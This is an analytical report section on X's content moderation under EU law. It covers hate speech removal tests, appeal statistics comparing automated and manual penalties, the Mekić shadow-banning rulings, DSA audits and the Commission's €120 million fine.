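X did much better in an exercise that ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The European Commission organised it under a code of conduct on illegal hate speech that X has signed. Organisations from across the EU gathered more than 2,000 cases on five platforms. INACH coordinated the work and published the results (INACH, 2026).

| Platform | Removed after ordinary reports | Removed after trusted partners' reports | Ordinary reports that received no feedback |
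|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 19% |
| Facebook | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| X | 53% | 53% | 41% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 13% |
| YouTube | 27% | no figure | 74% |

Trusted partners are organisations that report through a special channel. X removed about half of what they reported and about half of what ordinary users reported.

X tended either to answer reports quickly or not to answer at all. It responded to 55 percent within 24 hours and to fewer than 5 percent during the rest of the week. INACH does not show how many of the unanswered reports concerned posts that stayed up, so it is unclear whether X left posts up mainly because it failed to deal with reports or because it disagreed with the people who made them about what counts as illegal hate speech.

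X may have improved since 2023, but the two tests differ too much to measure the change. The Center reported posts that it thought broke X's rules, while the EU exercise covered hate speech that is illegal under national law. X had also agreed to take part in the EU exercise and may have handled reports more carefully as a result.

According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the exercise mainly tested speed. Platforms had promised to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours, and X would have exceeded that target by about five percentage points, based on INACH's figures.

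The Commission also found that every participating platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, partly because monitors had used the wrong reporting channels. This makes comparisons between the platforms doubtful. The other platforms may have received many reports that they could fairly reject, while X may have received better reports or checked them less closely.

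Seven such exercises took place under the earlier version of the code, which dates from 2016. Their figures predate Musk's takeover, but the Commission warns that the method has changed too much to compare them with later results.

Organisations in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands noticed that X often hid a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere. INACH does not say whether it counted these posts as removed. That choice would affect X's 53 percent figure more than other platforms' figures, because the monitors associated the practice most with X.

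In the same exercise, no platform removed any text or video in Maltese, even though the monitors supplied translations with their reports. A shortage of Maltese speakers can't fully explain this, unless reviewers never saw the translations, didn't read them or didn't trust them.

Spain's official observatory on racism, OBERAXE, runs a similar check every month. Platforms removed 65 percent of the content it reported in May 2026, with TikTok, X and Instagram removing the most, according to Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content*. This is a good result for X, but we can't tell how good without a figure for X alone.

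How a post was reported seems to have mattered a great deal in Spain. OBERAXE gives a removal figure of 53 percent for its notices as a trusted flagger, a status that gives an organisation's reports priority, and 12 percent for ordinary reports. These are probably shares of everything it reported, not separate success rates, because they add up to 65 percent. In an earlier bulletin for December, Spain's Ministry of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration gave a total of 62 percent but said that platforms had removed only 14 percent within 24 hours. A member of the public who reports a post once may therefore be much less likely to get it removed than the headline figure suggests.

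### X's own outcomes for reports of illegal content

X's figures cover far more reports than any outside test. Between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, its staff closed 243,830 reports of illegal content from the EU and found no violation in 128,916 of them, or 53 percent. X took a median of 2.7 hours to handle reports of illegal content.

| Type of report | Closed by people | Post hidden in one country | Other action | No violation found |
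|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal or harmful speech | 103,114 | 36% | 4% | 61% |
| Protection of minors | 34,292 | 3% | 84% | 13% |
| Violence | 20,266 | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| Intellectual property | 19,244 | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| Scams and fraud | 18,783 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Non-consensual behaviour | 2,639 | 22% | 8% | 69% |
| All reports, including other types | 243,830 | 26% | 21% | 53% |

The 53 percent of reports that were rejected may include valid ones that reviewers misjudged. Many people also report posts that are offensive but lawful, or use the form to attack their opponents. X's table doesn't separate wrong rejections from correct ones, so the 53 percent is not an error rate. To estimate the error rate, independent lawyers would have to judge a random sample of the rejected reports again.

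X acted on 87 percent of reports about the protection of minors but only 18 percent of those about scams and fraud. The gap may exist because child abuse is easier to recognise than a fraudulent offer, or because people who report scams are more often wrong.

The table also partly supports the Michigan study. X acted on 59 percent of reports about intellectual property and 31 percent of those about non-consensual behaviour. The study found a much larger gap in the same direction, 100 percent against 0. However, "non-consensual behaviour" may include more than intimate images, and all the reports in the table invoked a law, whereas the study's nudity reports relied only on X's own policy.

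When X did act on illegal or harmful speech, it hid the post in one country about nine times out of ten. This fits what the monitors saw in late 2025. A tester therefore has to check from the right country, because a post hidden from users in Germany would still be visible to a researcher in London, who might wrongly record that X had failed to act.

X's median handling time of 2.7 hours is compatible with some reports receiving no answer in three weeks, because the figures describe different processes. The median covers legal reports that X resolved, so a report that nobody opened would not affect it. Half of the resolved reports took longer than the median, and some people could have waited much longer. Ofcom monitors X's response times in the UK separately.

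X quickly decided on reports made under a law, according to its own figures and the Michigan test. This is consistent with X assigning its reviewers first to reports it could be punished for ignoring. The Center's tests fit the same pattern, but nobody has checked this explanation by reporting the same hateful posts under both EU law and X's rules.

### The lawsuit against the Center

Besides criticising the Center's methods, X was suing the group over earlier reports by the time of the November 2023 test. The Daily Beast quotes X's allegation that the Center had run a "scare campaign to drive away advertisers".

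X's claims included breach of contract and violation of a US computer fraud law, according to EFF, which has supported the Center in court. The contract claim concerned scraping (the automated collection of data from a website), which X's terms forbid.

On 25 March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center. He applied a California law that lets defendants quickly end lawsuits aimed at their speech on public issues. MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* quotes his conclusion that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". NDTV's *Elon Musk's X Corp Appeals Dismissal Of Lawsuit Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. X argued that its claims were about data security, not speech. The Center replied that X's real complaint was about the Center's reports.

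The dismissal doesn't show whether the Center's removal figures are right, and a successful appeal wouldn't either, because the court did not have to decide how many hateful posts X should have removed. But the lawsuit could discourage researchers from checking X's claims. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported the Center, argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. A small reporting test is less vulnerable to a scraping claim than a large study, because a few people can collect 300 posts by hand, but a researcher who fears a lawsuit may decide not to publish even a small test.

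### Why a reported post may stay up

These tests are only indirect evidence that automation at X has failed, though critics sometimes cite them as proof. The testers found the posts themselves, and a classifier's failure to detect a post doesn't explain what X did after someone reported it.

X could have left a post up because nobody dealt with the report, because software rejected it, or because a reviewer looked at the post and found no violation. It may also have applied a label that the tester didn't count. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Hiring more reviewers would help if reports were waiting unread, but would do little if X's rules allowed the post.

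Unanswered reports are the most likely explanation for the Michigan result. X sent no decision, and the posts had averaged only eight views, so software that ranks reports by urgency might have put these reports near the bottom of the queue. A low ranking wouldn't explain the Center's results as easily, because the 100 accounts in its study together had more than a million followers.

Software closed fewer than 1 percent of reports of illegal content, so automatic rejection is unlikely to explain many of their outcomes. X's tables don't give this figure for reports under X's own rules, which are the kind the Center submitted, so software could have rejected most of the Center's reports or none of them.

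Many of the posts that stay up after a legal report probably do so because a person rejected the report. X's staff rejected about 129,000 such reports in five months. If too many of those decisions were wrong, reviewers may have been rushed, unable to read the language, or working under instructions that set a high threshold for removal. The staff cuts could have contributed to the first two problems, but management could have chosen a high threshold with any number of reviewers.

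The posts reported by the Center are also some evidence about automated detection, because several had been online for weeks or months before the Center reported them. X's software had either missed them, flagged them for reviewers who left them up, or restricted their reach without removing them. The Michigan images were online for at least ten days before the first reports, but they are weaker evidence because they looked like ordinary adult content, which the software would not be expected to flag.

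None of these tests can show that reporting worked better before the 2022 cuts. A stronger test would take a random sample of new posts before other users had reported them, and have people outside the testing organisation judge which ones broke the rules. The testers would report some under X's rules and similar ones under EU law, check for labels, view each post from several countries, and keep every reply from X. Even then, only X could reveal whether a person had opened each report, which matters most for judging how much it relies on automation.

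## Wrongful suspensions and the appeals process

Between 21 October 2023 and 30 September 2024, EU users filed about 632,000 complaints about penalties under X's own rules, and X granted about 119,000 of them. The figures leave out people who were wrongly penalized but did not complain, including some who never knew they had been penalized.

### Thirty mobile networks, December 2022

On Sunday 11 December 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that "the bots are in for a surprise tomorrow". Platformer's *How Elon botched his war on bots* reports that Twitter then stopped sending text messages to people on mobile networks it had identified as carrying a lot of spam in certain countries. This affected anyone on those networks who logged in with a texted code. Twitter went on to block about 30 carriers completely. Hundreds of thousands of accounts lost access, mostly in Russia, Indonesia, India and Malaysia.

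To stop spammers, Twitter blocked the main carriers in India and Russia, which also cut off everyone else on those networks. It lifted the block after 70 minutes, when complaints came in, and then told the carriers that the cause was "routing configuration changes". Users had nothing to appeal, because Twitter had not suspended any accounts.

Employees chose which networks to block, so this was not automated enforcement and is not evidence of the quality of Twitter's classifiers. It does show what could go wrong when a company with few remaining engineers made large changes in a hurry. Platformer also quotes an employee who said that Smyte, a tool for spotting abnormal behaviour, had been unstable for at least a week. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Twitter was "biasing towards moving quickly" and would sort out some details afterwards. Twitter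 could correct this mistake within hours because telephone companies complained, but a single user whom software penalises by mistake is much easier to overlook.

### Danny Mekić's hidden account

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and journalist, posted a link to a news story about an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. He complained that hundreds of millions of people would have their chats scanned to find a fairly small number of criminals. The post included the story's headline, which contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography), and X's scanner flagged the post.

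X hid Mekić's account and posts from search. It also stopped suggesting his name when people tried to mention him, and kept his posts out of the timelines of users who did not follow him. X did not tell him, and he found out two days later when other users said they could not find him. On 16 October X reviewed the case, decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. He learned which post had led to the restriction from a letter dated 12 January 2024, after he had taken X to court.

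This was very probably automated enforcement. X wrote that it had "automated mechanisms" that analyse posts for signs of child exploitation and may then restrict their reach, and neither X nor the courts mentioned a person deciding on the penalty first. X also said it had safeguards to avoid penalising journalists and researchers, although Mekić was both, as X pointed out in court.

The mistake could have had worse consequences, because when X's automated systems remove child exploitation content, the company reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Mekić asked whether X had passed his data to the organisation. X may well not have shared it, since it had not removed his post, but a user who doesn't know about a flag has no reason to ask.

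Restrictions like his are also missing from X's statistics. The EU reports have no row for accounts that X hid from search because of suspected child exploitation, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### The rulings on explanation and human contact

Mekić represented himself in two cases before Amsterdam's district court. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) decided the first, about his contract and the DSA, on 5 July 2024. It used the European small claims procedure, which is meant to simplify cross-border disputes worth up to €5,000.

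X argued that Mekić had been able to use its main functions throughout, and that its terms allowed it to withdraw paid services "at any time and for any reason". The judge held that such terms were unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract. The judge accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse material justifies intervention, but Mekić had not spread any, and it made no difference to the outcome that the alert came from an automated system. X had to refund him $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription.

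The judge found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, which requires a clear and specific statement of reasons for a penalty. X relied on three messages. The first was an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". The second was too general, and X could not prove that Mekić had received it. The third, the January letter, did not explain how he could challenge the decision. X said that its size made individual explanations impossible, but the judge answered that the DSA puts extra duties on large platforms. Even so, the judge refused to formally declare that X had broken Article 17, because Mekić knew the reason by then and had not claimed any harm from the breach.

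The judge applied Article 12, which requires platforms to give users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. When Mekić tried to object to the restriction on his account, the form returned an error message. He had also found an email address, but he could reach it only through an English-language page. The judge ordered X to give him a proper contact point within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

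Leerssen (2024) wrote in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling on Article 17 and "shadow banning", the practice of hiding a user's posts without telling them. He also called it the first award of damages under the DSA, although the judge based the $1.87 on the contract. The judge did not, however, forbid automated penalties or decide whether a person must read every appeal, and the order to provide a contact point applied only to Mekić.

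### The fight over X's internal log

In the second case, Mekić asked X what it had recorded about him, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The same district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) ruled on 4 July 2024 that X's reply was inadequate. X had mostly referred him to sections of its privacy policy, which explained how it might use people's data but not how it had used his.

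The court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the restriction, including the factors used to make it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels attached to the user's account, and his entries in Guano, an internal system that logs the actions X takes on each account. X had a month to comply before a penalty of €4,000 a day began.

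ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed. X argued that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate its systems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself before ruling on 14 April 2026. Blik op Nieuws' *X moet persoonsgegevens van gebruiker vrijgeven* reports that X must disclose almost everything except employees' names and the exact times of their actions. According to EFE's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos*, the daily penalty stands and has no upper limit.

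These exceptions matter to anyone who wants to know whether software acted alone. A log entry with the name blacked out should still show that an employee acted. But without exact times, the user can't tell whether seconds or hours passed between the flag and the penalty, which would be a good clue to whether anyone looked at the post.

The ruling gives other users in the EU a strong argument for seeing their own logs. Three days later, two Dutch members of parliament asked the government how the ruling would affect the right of access (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). But Mekić needed two and a half years and several court victories to get an explanation of a restriction that lasted less than a week.

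### From the notice to the reply

An ordinary appeal should start with a notice from X. Under the DSA, the notice must state the penalty and its duration, the facts and rule X relied on, whether X used automation, and how the user can object. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. X's complaint form has an open text field, so the user can explain, for example, that an apparent threat was a song lyric.

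When a complaint concerns a decision about illegal content, X says its reviewers first check the content against X's rules and then, if it breaks none of them, against local law. They can ask for a second or third opinion, or pass the case to policy specialists and finally to X's lawyers. But X received only 667 complaints of this kind between October 2023 and March 2024, compared with 343,652 about penalties under its own rules.

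If X rejects the complaint, the user can turn to an independent dispute body or a court.

### Does a person read the appeal?

X answered half of the complaints about its own rules within 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes. Human reviewers could have done this. At the earlier estimate of five minutes per complaint, handling them all would have taken about 22 reviewers a day. X's teams work around the clock, so a reviewer could easily open an appeal within 20 minutes if X put appeals at the front of the queue.

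The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise complaints, but a company could read this as permission to let software propose the answers while employees check some of them. X does not say that its moderators work on every complaint.

The report for April to September 2024 gives a better clue, because it lists median response times by country and type of penalty.

| Median time to answer a complaint | Suspension | Restricted reach label | Content action |
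|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Germany | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 7.8 days |
| Italy | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 14.6 days |
| Netherlands | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 14.4 days |
| Spain | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.3 hours |

German users who complained about a suspension typically got an answer in about six minutes, while those who complained about a "content action" (X's term, which presumably covers mainly removals) waited more than a week. People probably handled the slower complaints, since software doesn't build up that kind of backlog. It is less clear how the suspension complaints were answered so quickly. X may have given them priority, but software may also have settled many of them, for example by restoring accounts suspended as suspected spam once they passed an automatic check.

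A shortage of people who read the language explains little of the delay. X listed no moderators for Dutch, Finnish or Romanian, yet Dutch and Finnish users waited more than two weeks for answers to complaints about content, while Romanian users waited 1.3 hours. Six countries had median waits between 341 and 358 hours, which suggests that X left those complaints unanswered in one queue and then cleared them together.

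X reversed 46 percent of the reach labels that users contested in those six months. A classifier that scored the same post again would give the same answer, so the review must have done more than repeat the original decision. The reviewer could have been a person or a different model. X could settle this by publishing the share of complaints that an employee opened before the reply was sent.

### Which appeals succeed

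Users' chances of success depend heavily on the penalty they contest.

| Complaint about | Complaints, October 2023 to March 2024 | Succeeded | Complaints, April to September 2024 | Succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspension | 285,785 | 12% | 236,825 | 25% |
| Content action | 39,858 | 9% | 30,884 | 9% |
| Restricted reach label | 11,650 | 55% | 16,521 | 46% |
| Sensitive media action | 5,212 | 53% | 2,475 | 72% |
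| Live feature action | 1,147 | 0% | 1,797 | under 0.1% |
| All | 343,652 | 14% | 288,502 | 25% |

Between October and March, 55 percent of complaints about reach labels succeeded, but only 12 percent of those about suspensions did. One likely reason is that software applied most of the labels, which were all for hateful conduct, and it has to interpret what people mean to identify such conduct. Users may also be more selective about contesting labels. A suspended spammer loses the whole account and may as well appeal, whereas somebody with a label on one post may complain only if the label seems plainly wrong. X also risks less by removing a label than by readmitting an offender, so it may grant complaints about labels more readily.

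X granted only one of 2,944 complaints about restrictions on live features over the two periods. It is more likely that the restrictions had expired before X replied, or that the appeal was a formality, than that X imposed them with near-perfect accuracy. The median response took days in most countries.

### Appeals and reversals up to March 2024

X also divides its figures according to whether software or a person imposed the penalty.

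| October 2023 to March 2024 | Automated | Manual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalties that users appealed | 1.5% | 7.22% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 17.07% | 9.26% |
| Penalties that X reversed on appeal | 0.26% | 0.67% |

The last row is the product of the first two. For automated penalties, 1.5 percent of 17.07 percent is about 0.26 percent. None of these numbers is an error rate, so they don't show whether software or people make more mistakes, even though the middle row is nearly twice as high for software and the last row is over twice as high for people.

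The low appeal rate for automated penalties is mostly a result of spam, which accounted for 93 percent of those penalties. A spammer who runs thousands of accounts has little reason to contest each suspension when he can open new ones. In the extreme case where nobody suspended for spam appealed, all the roughly 174,000 appeals against automated penalties would have come from the 769,641 imposed for other reasons, and X would have reversed 3.9 percent of those. The same assumption gives 1.2 percent for manual penalties, so X's published figures are compatible with a reversal rate about three times as high for automated penalties as for manual ones.

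Wronged users may also give up, or appeal and lose. The share of penalties that X reverses is roughly *w* × *a* × *s*, where *w* is the share of penalties that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal, and *s* the share of those who win. Only the product, 0.26 percent, is known. If half of wronged users appealed and 90 percent of them won, about 0.6 percent of automated penalties would have been wrong, or 66,000 in the EU in five months. If only a tenth appealed and half of them won, about 5 percent would have been wrong, or almost 600,000. Accounting for guilty users who win their appeals would lower both estimates.

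X's two sets of figures don't match either. The appeal rates imply about 240,000 appeals, but the complaints table lists 343,652. Some users may have complained more than once, as many did at Twitter in 2022. Others may have contested penalties from before the period began.

The next report contains appeal rates above 100 percent, including one of 1,304.6 percent for manual suspensions over intellectual property, so X must have been counting something other than the share of penalties that users contest. If it counted repeated appeals, the success rates understate the share of users who eventually win. Someone who loses twice and wins on the third attempt would count as one success in three appeals. X also made plain errors, such as listing nine successful complaints from Croatia in its table on illegal content when it had received only one from there.

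### Software and people on similar cases

X broke down the figures for April to September 2024 by policy and language, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below covers reach labels for hateful conduct, the only kind of label that both software and people applied. The last two columns show the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Language | Successful appeals, automated | Successful appeals, manual | All labels reversed, automated | All labels reversed, manual |
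|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dutch | 62% | 46% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| English | 57% | 45% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| French | 69% | 53% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| German | 61% | 45% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Italian | 62% | 44% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Polish | 49% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 54% | 51% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

In all seven languages, users contested the software's labels more often than the reviewers' labels and won more often when they did. X therefore reversed automated labels at 1.5 to 4 times the rate of reviewers' labels. This is the best evidence in X's reports that its software wrongly penalises people more often than its reviewers do, at least for hateful conduct.

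The comparison is still imperfect because most of the manual labels went to posts that users had already reported as offensive, while the software had to find posts itself. It may therefore have labelled more borderline posts, but X could have sent those to a reviewer first.

Suspensions for spam show the same pattern. In German, 10.9 percent of appeals against automated suspensions succeeded, compared with 1.1 percent of appeals against manual ones. X reversed 0.49 percent of all automated suspensions and 0.28 percent of manual ones, even though the automated suspensions attracted fewer appeals. The overall figures for the previous six months had shown the opposite because software handled so much of the spam, which users rarely appeal, while people handled more of the cases that users contest.

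The reviewers' decisions were also unreliable. When people applied reach labels for abuse and harassment, at least half of the appeals succeeded in every language for which X gives a figure, and in several languages all of them did. Some of these percentages are probably based on a handful of cases. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to assume a penalty is sound just because a person imposed it.

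#### Child exploitation

Software did better on suspensions for child exploitation. In nearly every language, fewer than 1 percent of appeals against automated suspensions succeeded, while the success rate for appeals against manual ones ranged from 0 to 11 percent. One would expect this if most automated suspensions came from matches with known images, which are hard to dispute.

However, X recorded more than 40 appeals for every 100 automated suspensions in most languages. Innocent users would appeal, but guilty users also have reason to, since the penalty is usually permanent, and some may have appealed repeatedly. The low success rate would be the same whether the suspensions were almost always right or the system rejected every appeal.

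Independent specialists could tell the two possibilities apart by re-examining a random sample of rejected appeals. This would be a small job compared with the harm to someone X has wrongly suspended as a child abuser. Mekić's case shows that X's software looks for more than known images and can mistake a discussion of abuse for abuse itself.

### More successful appeals after March 2024

The success rate for complaints about suspensions rose from 12 to 25 percent between the two periods, and the number of successful complaints rose from about 215 to about 323 a day. X may have suspended more people by mistake or become better at admitting its mistakes.

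The number of suspensions does little to help decide between these explanations. X suspended about six times as many accounts a day in the second period, almost entirely for spam, yet complaints about suspensions fell by about a quarter. Successful complaints fell from 0.30 to 0.07 percent of suspensions. By that measure, X's enforcement became four times as accurate, although 50 percent more people were getting their accounts back each day. The owners of the additional suspended accounts evidently did not complain, and most of them were probably spammers.

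The share of complaints about suspensions that succeeded also varied by country, from 15 percent in Romania to 39 percent in Finland. X listed no moderators who read either country's main language. X may have wrongly suspended users in Finland more often, or rejected more of the valid appeals from users in Romania.

The success rate in X's 2025 report on terrorist content was lower, at about 10 percent, but that figure covers only the policy on violent and hateful groups, so it does not show a trend.

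### No out-of-court disputes

If X rejects a user's complaint, the DSA lets the user take the case to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind X, but X has to take part in good faith.

In both 2024 reports, X stated that "to date, zero disputes" had reached such a body. By the end of September 2024, X had rejected about 513,000 complaints under its own rules in less than a year. If users had taken one in a thousand of them further, there would have been about 500 disputes.

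Satisfaction with X's decisions is an unlikely explanation. EU countries had until February 2024 to appoint the regulators that certify dispute bodies, so hardly any users could have gone to one for most of the first period. Users also need to know that the option exists. The Court of Amsterdam found that none of X's valid messages to Mekić told him how to challenge the decision, whether through X's complaints system, a dispute body or the courts. If X omitted the same information from other notices, many users would have stopped after the first refusal.

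## What auditors, the EU and the UK have found

X's latest auditor approved its handling of appeals, the European Commission has fined it for poor transparency, and Ofcom has found that it reviews certain reports of illegal posts on time. None of these decisions establishes whether X judges the reported posts correctly or employs enough people to do so.

### The first audit, 2023–24

The DSA requires an auditor to mark a platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

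X first hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, which audited the year to 23 August 2024. FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) criticises X for not explaining in its terms of service how algorithms and human reviewers make decisions. FTI also wanted X's transparency report to give more detail about the accuracy of its automated tools and the safeguards it applied.

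The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules fairly, but X appeared to treat verified accounts and those with many followers differently from ordinary users. FTI's summary doesn't show how large the difference was, or whether software or reviewers caused it. Some unequal treatment is deliberate, since the code X released in August 2026 exempts accounts with a high reputation score from one of its spam checks.

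FTI confirmed that X promptly acknowledged reports of illegal content and told people the outcome. However, it could not gather enough evidence to decide whether X handled those reports in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. This gap is serious because an auditor with access to X's records is much better placed than an outsider to sample reports and judge the posts again.

FTI's harshest conclusions concerned systemic risks, which include threats to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health. Platforms must assess how their moderation systems affect these risks, so one would expect X's risk assessment to explain the effects of having fewer reviewers. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) quotes FTI as saying it had "not seen evidence" of robust and effective assessments.

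Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its moderation, recommendations, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but never produced it. FTI also objected that X treated its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts only as a way to reduce harm. It expected X to also weigh the harm that leaving those posts up may cause.

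Of the 19 services in the first round of audits, only X received negative conclusions on systemic risk. This doesn't prove that X had the worst risk assessment, because most of the other auditors only checked that the right procedures and documents existed.

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. Albert reports that in it X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. X argued that the Commission was already investigating these duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This was a reasonable argument against the more expensive changes, which X might have had to undo. But the Commission was very unlikely to object to X writing the missing assessment of data risks.

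### A new auditor, 2024–25

X then replaced FTI with the accountancy firm BDO. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO's overall opinion is negative only because it left ten of the 75 duties it counted untested. It did not test them because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. BDO reached a favourable conclusion on 51 of the other duties. For the remaining 14, it could check only X's procedures, because no relevant cases had come up.

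BDO wrote that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". That is accurate but flattering to X, because the ten untested duties include those where its compliance was most in doubt.

| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2023–24 | BDO, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain moderation in the terms of service | Partly compliant | Positive |
| Enforce rules fairly | Inconsistent | Positive |
| Publish details of moderation, including automation | Too little detail | Positive |
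| Handle reports of illegal content properly | Not enough evidence | Not tested |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Negative on two duties | Not tested |

BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors not to reach conclusions on many of the duties that the Commission is already investigating, since the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU laws require it, so the switch alone doesn't prove his point. But auditors who follow this advice give a platform less independent scrutiny where regulators have the strongest suspicions.

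#### How BDO tested moderation

The improvement between the audits may be due more to BDO's methods than to any change at X. To test whether X enforced its rules fairly, BDO questioned X and read the company's published rules and terms. It took fair enforcement to mean enforcement "in accordance with X's policies". BDO lists no comparison of how X treated large and small accounts, so its positive conclusion is weak evidence that the inconsistency FTI found had ended.

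BDO also rated the explanation of moderation in X's terms of service "Positive" but wrote in the same sentence that X had "partially complied", so one of the two must be a mistake.

BDO confirmed that X published the number, languages, qualifications and training of its moderators, but its conclusion on staffing doesn't cover whether the staff were adequate. X could meet the disclosure duty without listing anyone who read Dutch, as in its report for April to September 2024. BDO also confirmed that X published accuracy indicators for each EU language, but the checks it lists show only that X had included the figures. X published the April to September 2024 report during the period BDO examined, but BDO's conclusions on reporting don't mention the report's appeal rate of 1,304.6 percent.

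In its audit, BDO inspected decisions from X's complaint system and found that a qualified employee had made each one and that the decisions were "not made solely by automated means". This is the best published evidence that people decide appeals at X, and it weakens the suspicion that appeals answered within minutes must have been decided by software.

The published report hides how many decisions BDO inspected, though. If BDO checked 25 at random and found that a person had made every one, software could still have decided about a tenth of all complaints. BDO also doesn't report how long each person spent on a case or whether the decisions were right.

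BDO found that X's contact form for EU users reached an employee. This suggests that X had fixed the fault that led a Dutch court to order it to give Danny Mekić a proper contact point. BDO found no cases before an out-of-court dispute body. X's 2024 reports also listed none, so the total was apparently still zero at the end of June 2025.

When people often submit clearly unfounded reports, the DSA requires a platform to stop processing their reports for a reasonable period, after a warning and an individual assessment. BDO found that X had not done this to anyone, which is hard to reconcile with X's own reports. X wrote in 2024 that its software could close a report if the reporter "displays bad actor patterns". X may have ended that practice, or it may not regard closing individual reports as suspending the reporter.

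#### The next audit

BDO made no recommendations on enforcement, complaints or staffing, so X had little to answer on those subjects in its formal reply of September 2025 (X, 2025).

BDO also gave X a positive conclusion on the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, after checking that performance indicators and other information existed. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, five of the seven platforms that signed the code included audit results for it, while X did not report on each commitment separately.

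KPMG (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions across all platforms fell from 11 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the second. KPMG, which audits platforms itself, notes that the Commission's investigations limited the overall conclusions. A duty that moves from "negative" to "not tested" lowers the share of negative conclusions even if the platform changes nothing.

The third round of audits covers 2025–26. Platforms published the second round in late November 2025, so the next audit of X should appear around late November 2026.

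### The Commission's case and the €120 million fine

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. The case covers the ten duties that the auditor BDO did not test, and the first decision addressed only half of them.

| Subject | DSA provisions | Decision of 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid blue checkmark | 25.1 | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements | 39.1–39.3 | Breach |
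| Researchers' access to public data | 40.12 | Breach |
| Handling reports of illegal content | 16.5, 16.6 | Not covered |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | 34.1, 34.2, 35.1 | Not covered |

The Commission fined X €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that the checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, and that the advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. X also obstructed researchers who wanted public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

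None of these grounds concerns the number of moderators, the accuracy of X's software or the illegal posts it left up, so critics who cite the fine as proof that automated moderation failed are wrong. The ground about data access is somewhat relevant to moderation, because outsiders need data to measure what X misses.

Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's wider business empire.

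X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would change the checkmark, and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for advertising and data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, and its terms will no longer forbid them from scraping it. This should help the kind of large study that X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate could have discouraged.

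The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had called the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of X's proposals for auditing the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway but clarified several points that X must take into account. X has six months to make the changes, after which an external auditor will check them. X must carry out any recommendations from the auditor in full, whereas after the first yearly audit it could refuse recommendations if it gave reasons.

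#### Illegal content and moderation

In the rest of the case, which matters more for automated moderation, the Commission is examining whether X handles reports of illegal content properly and whether it has assessed and reduced the risks its service creates. The Commission's May 2024 request for information about X's shrinking moderation team is part of this inquiry. The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* described the hate speech proceeding as still open in May 2026, almost two and a half years after it began.

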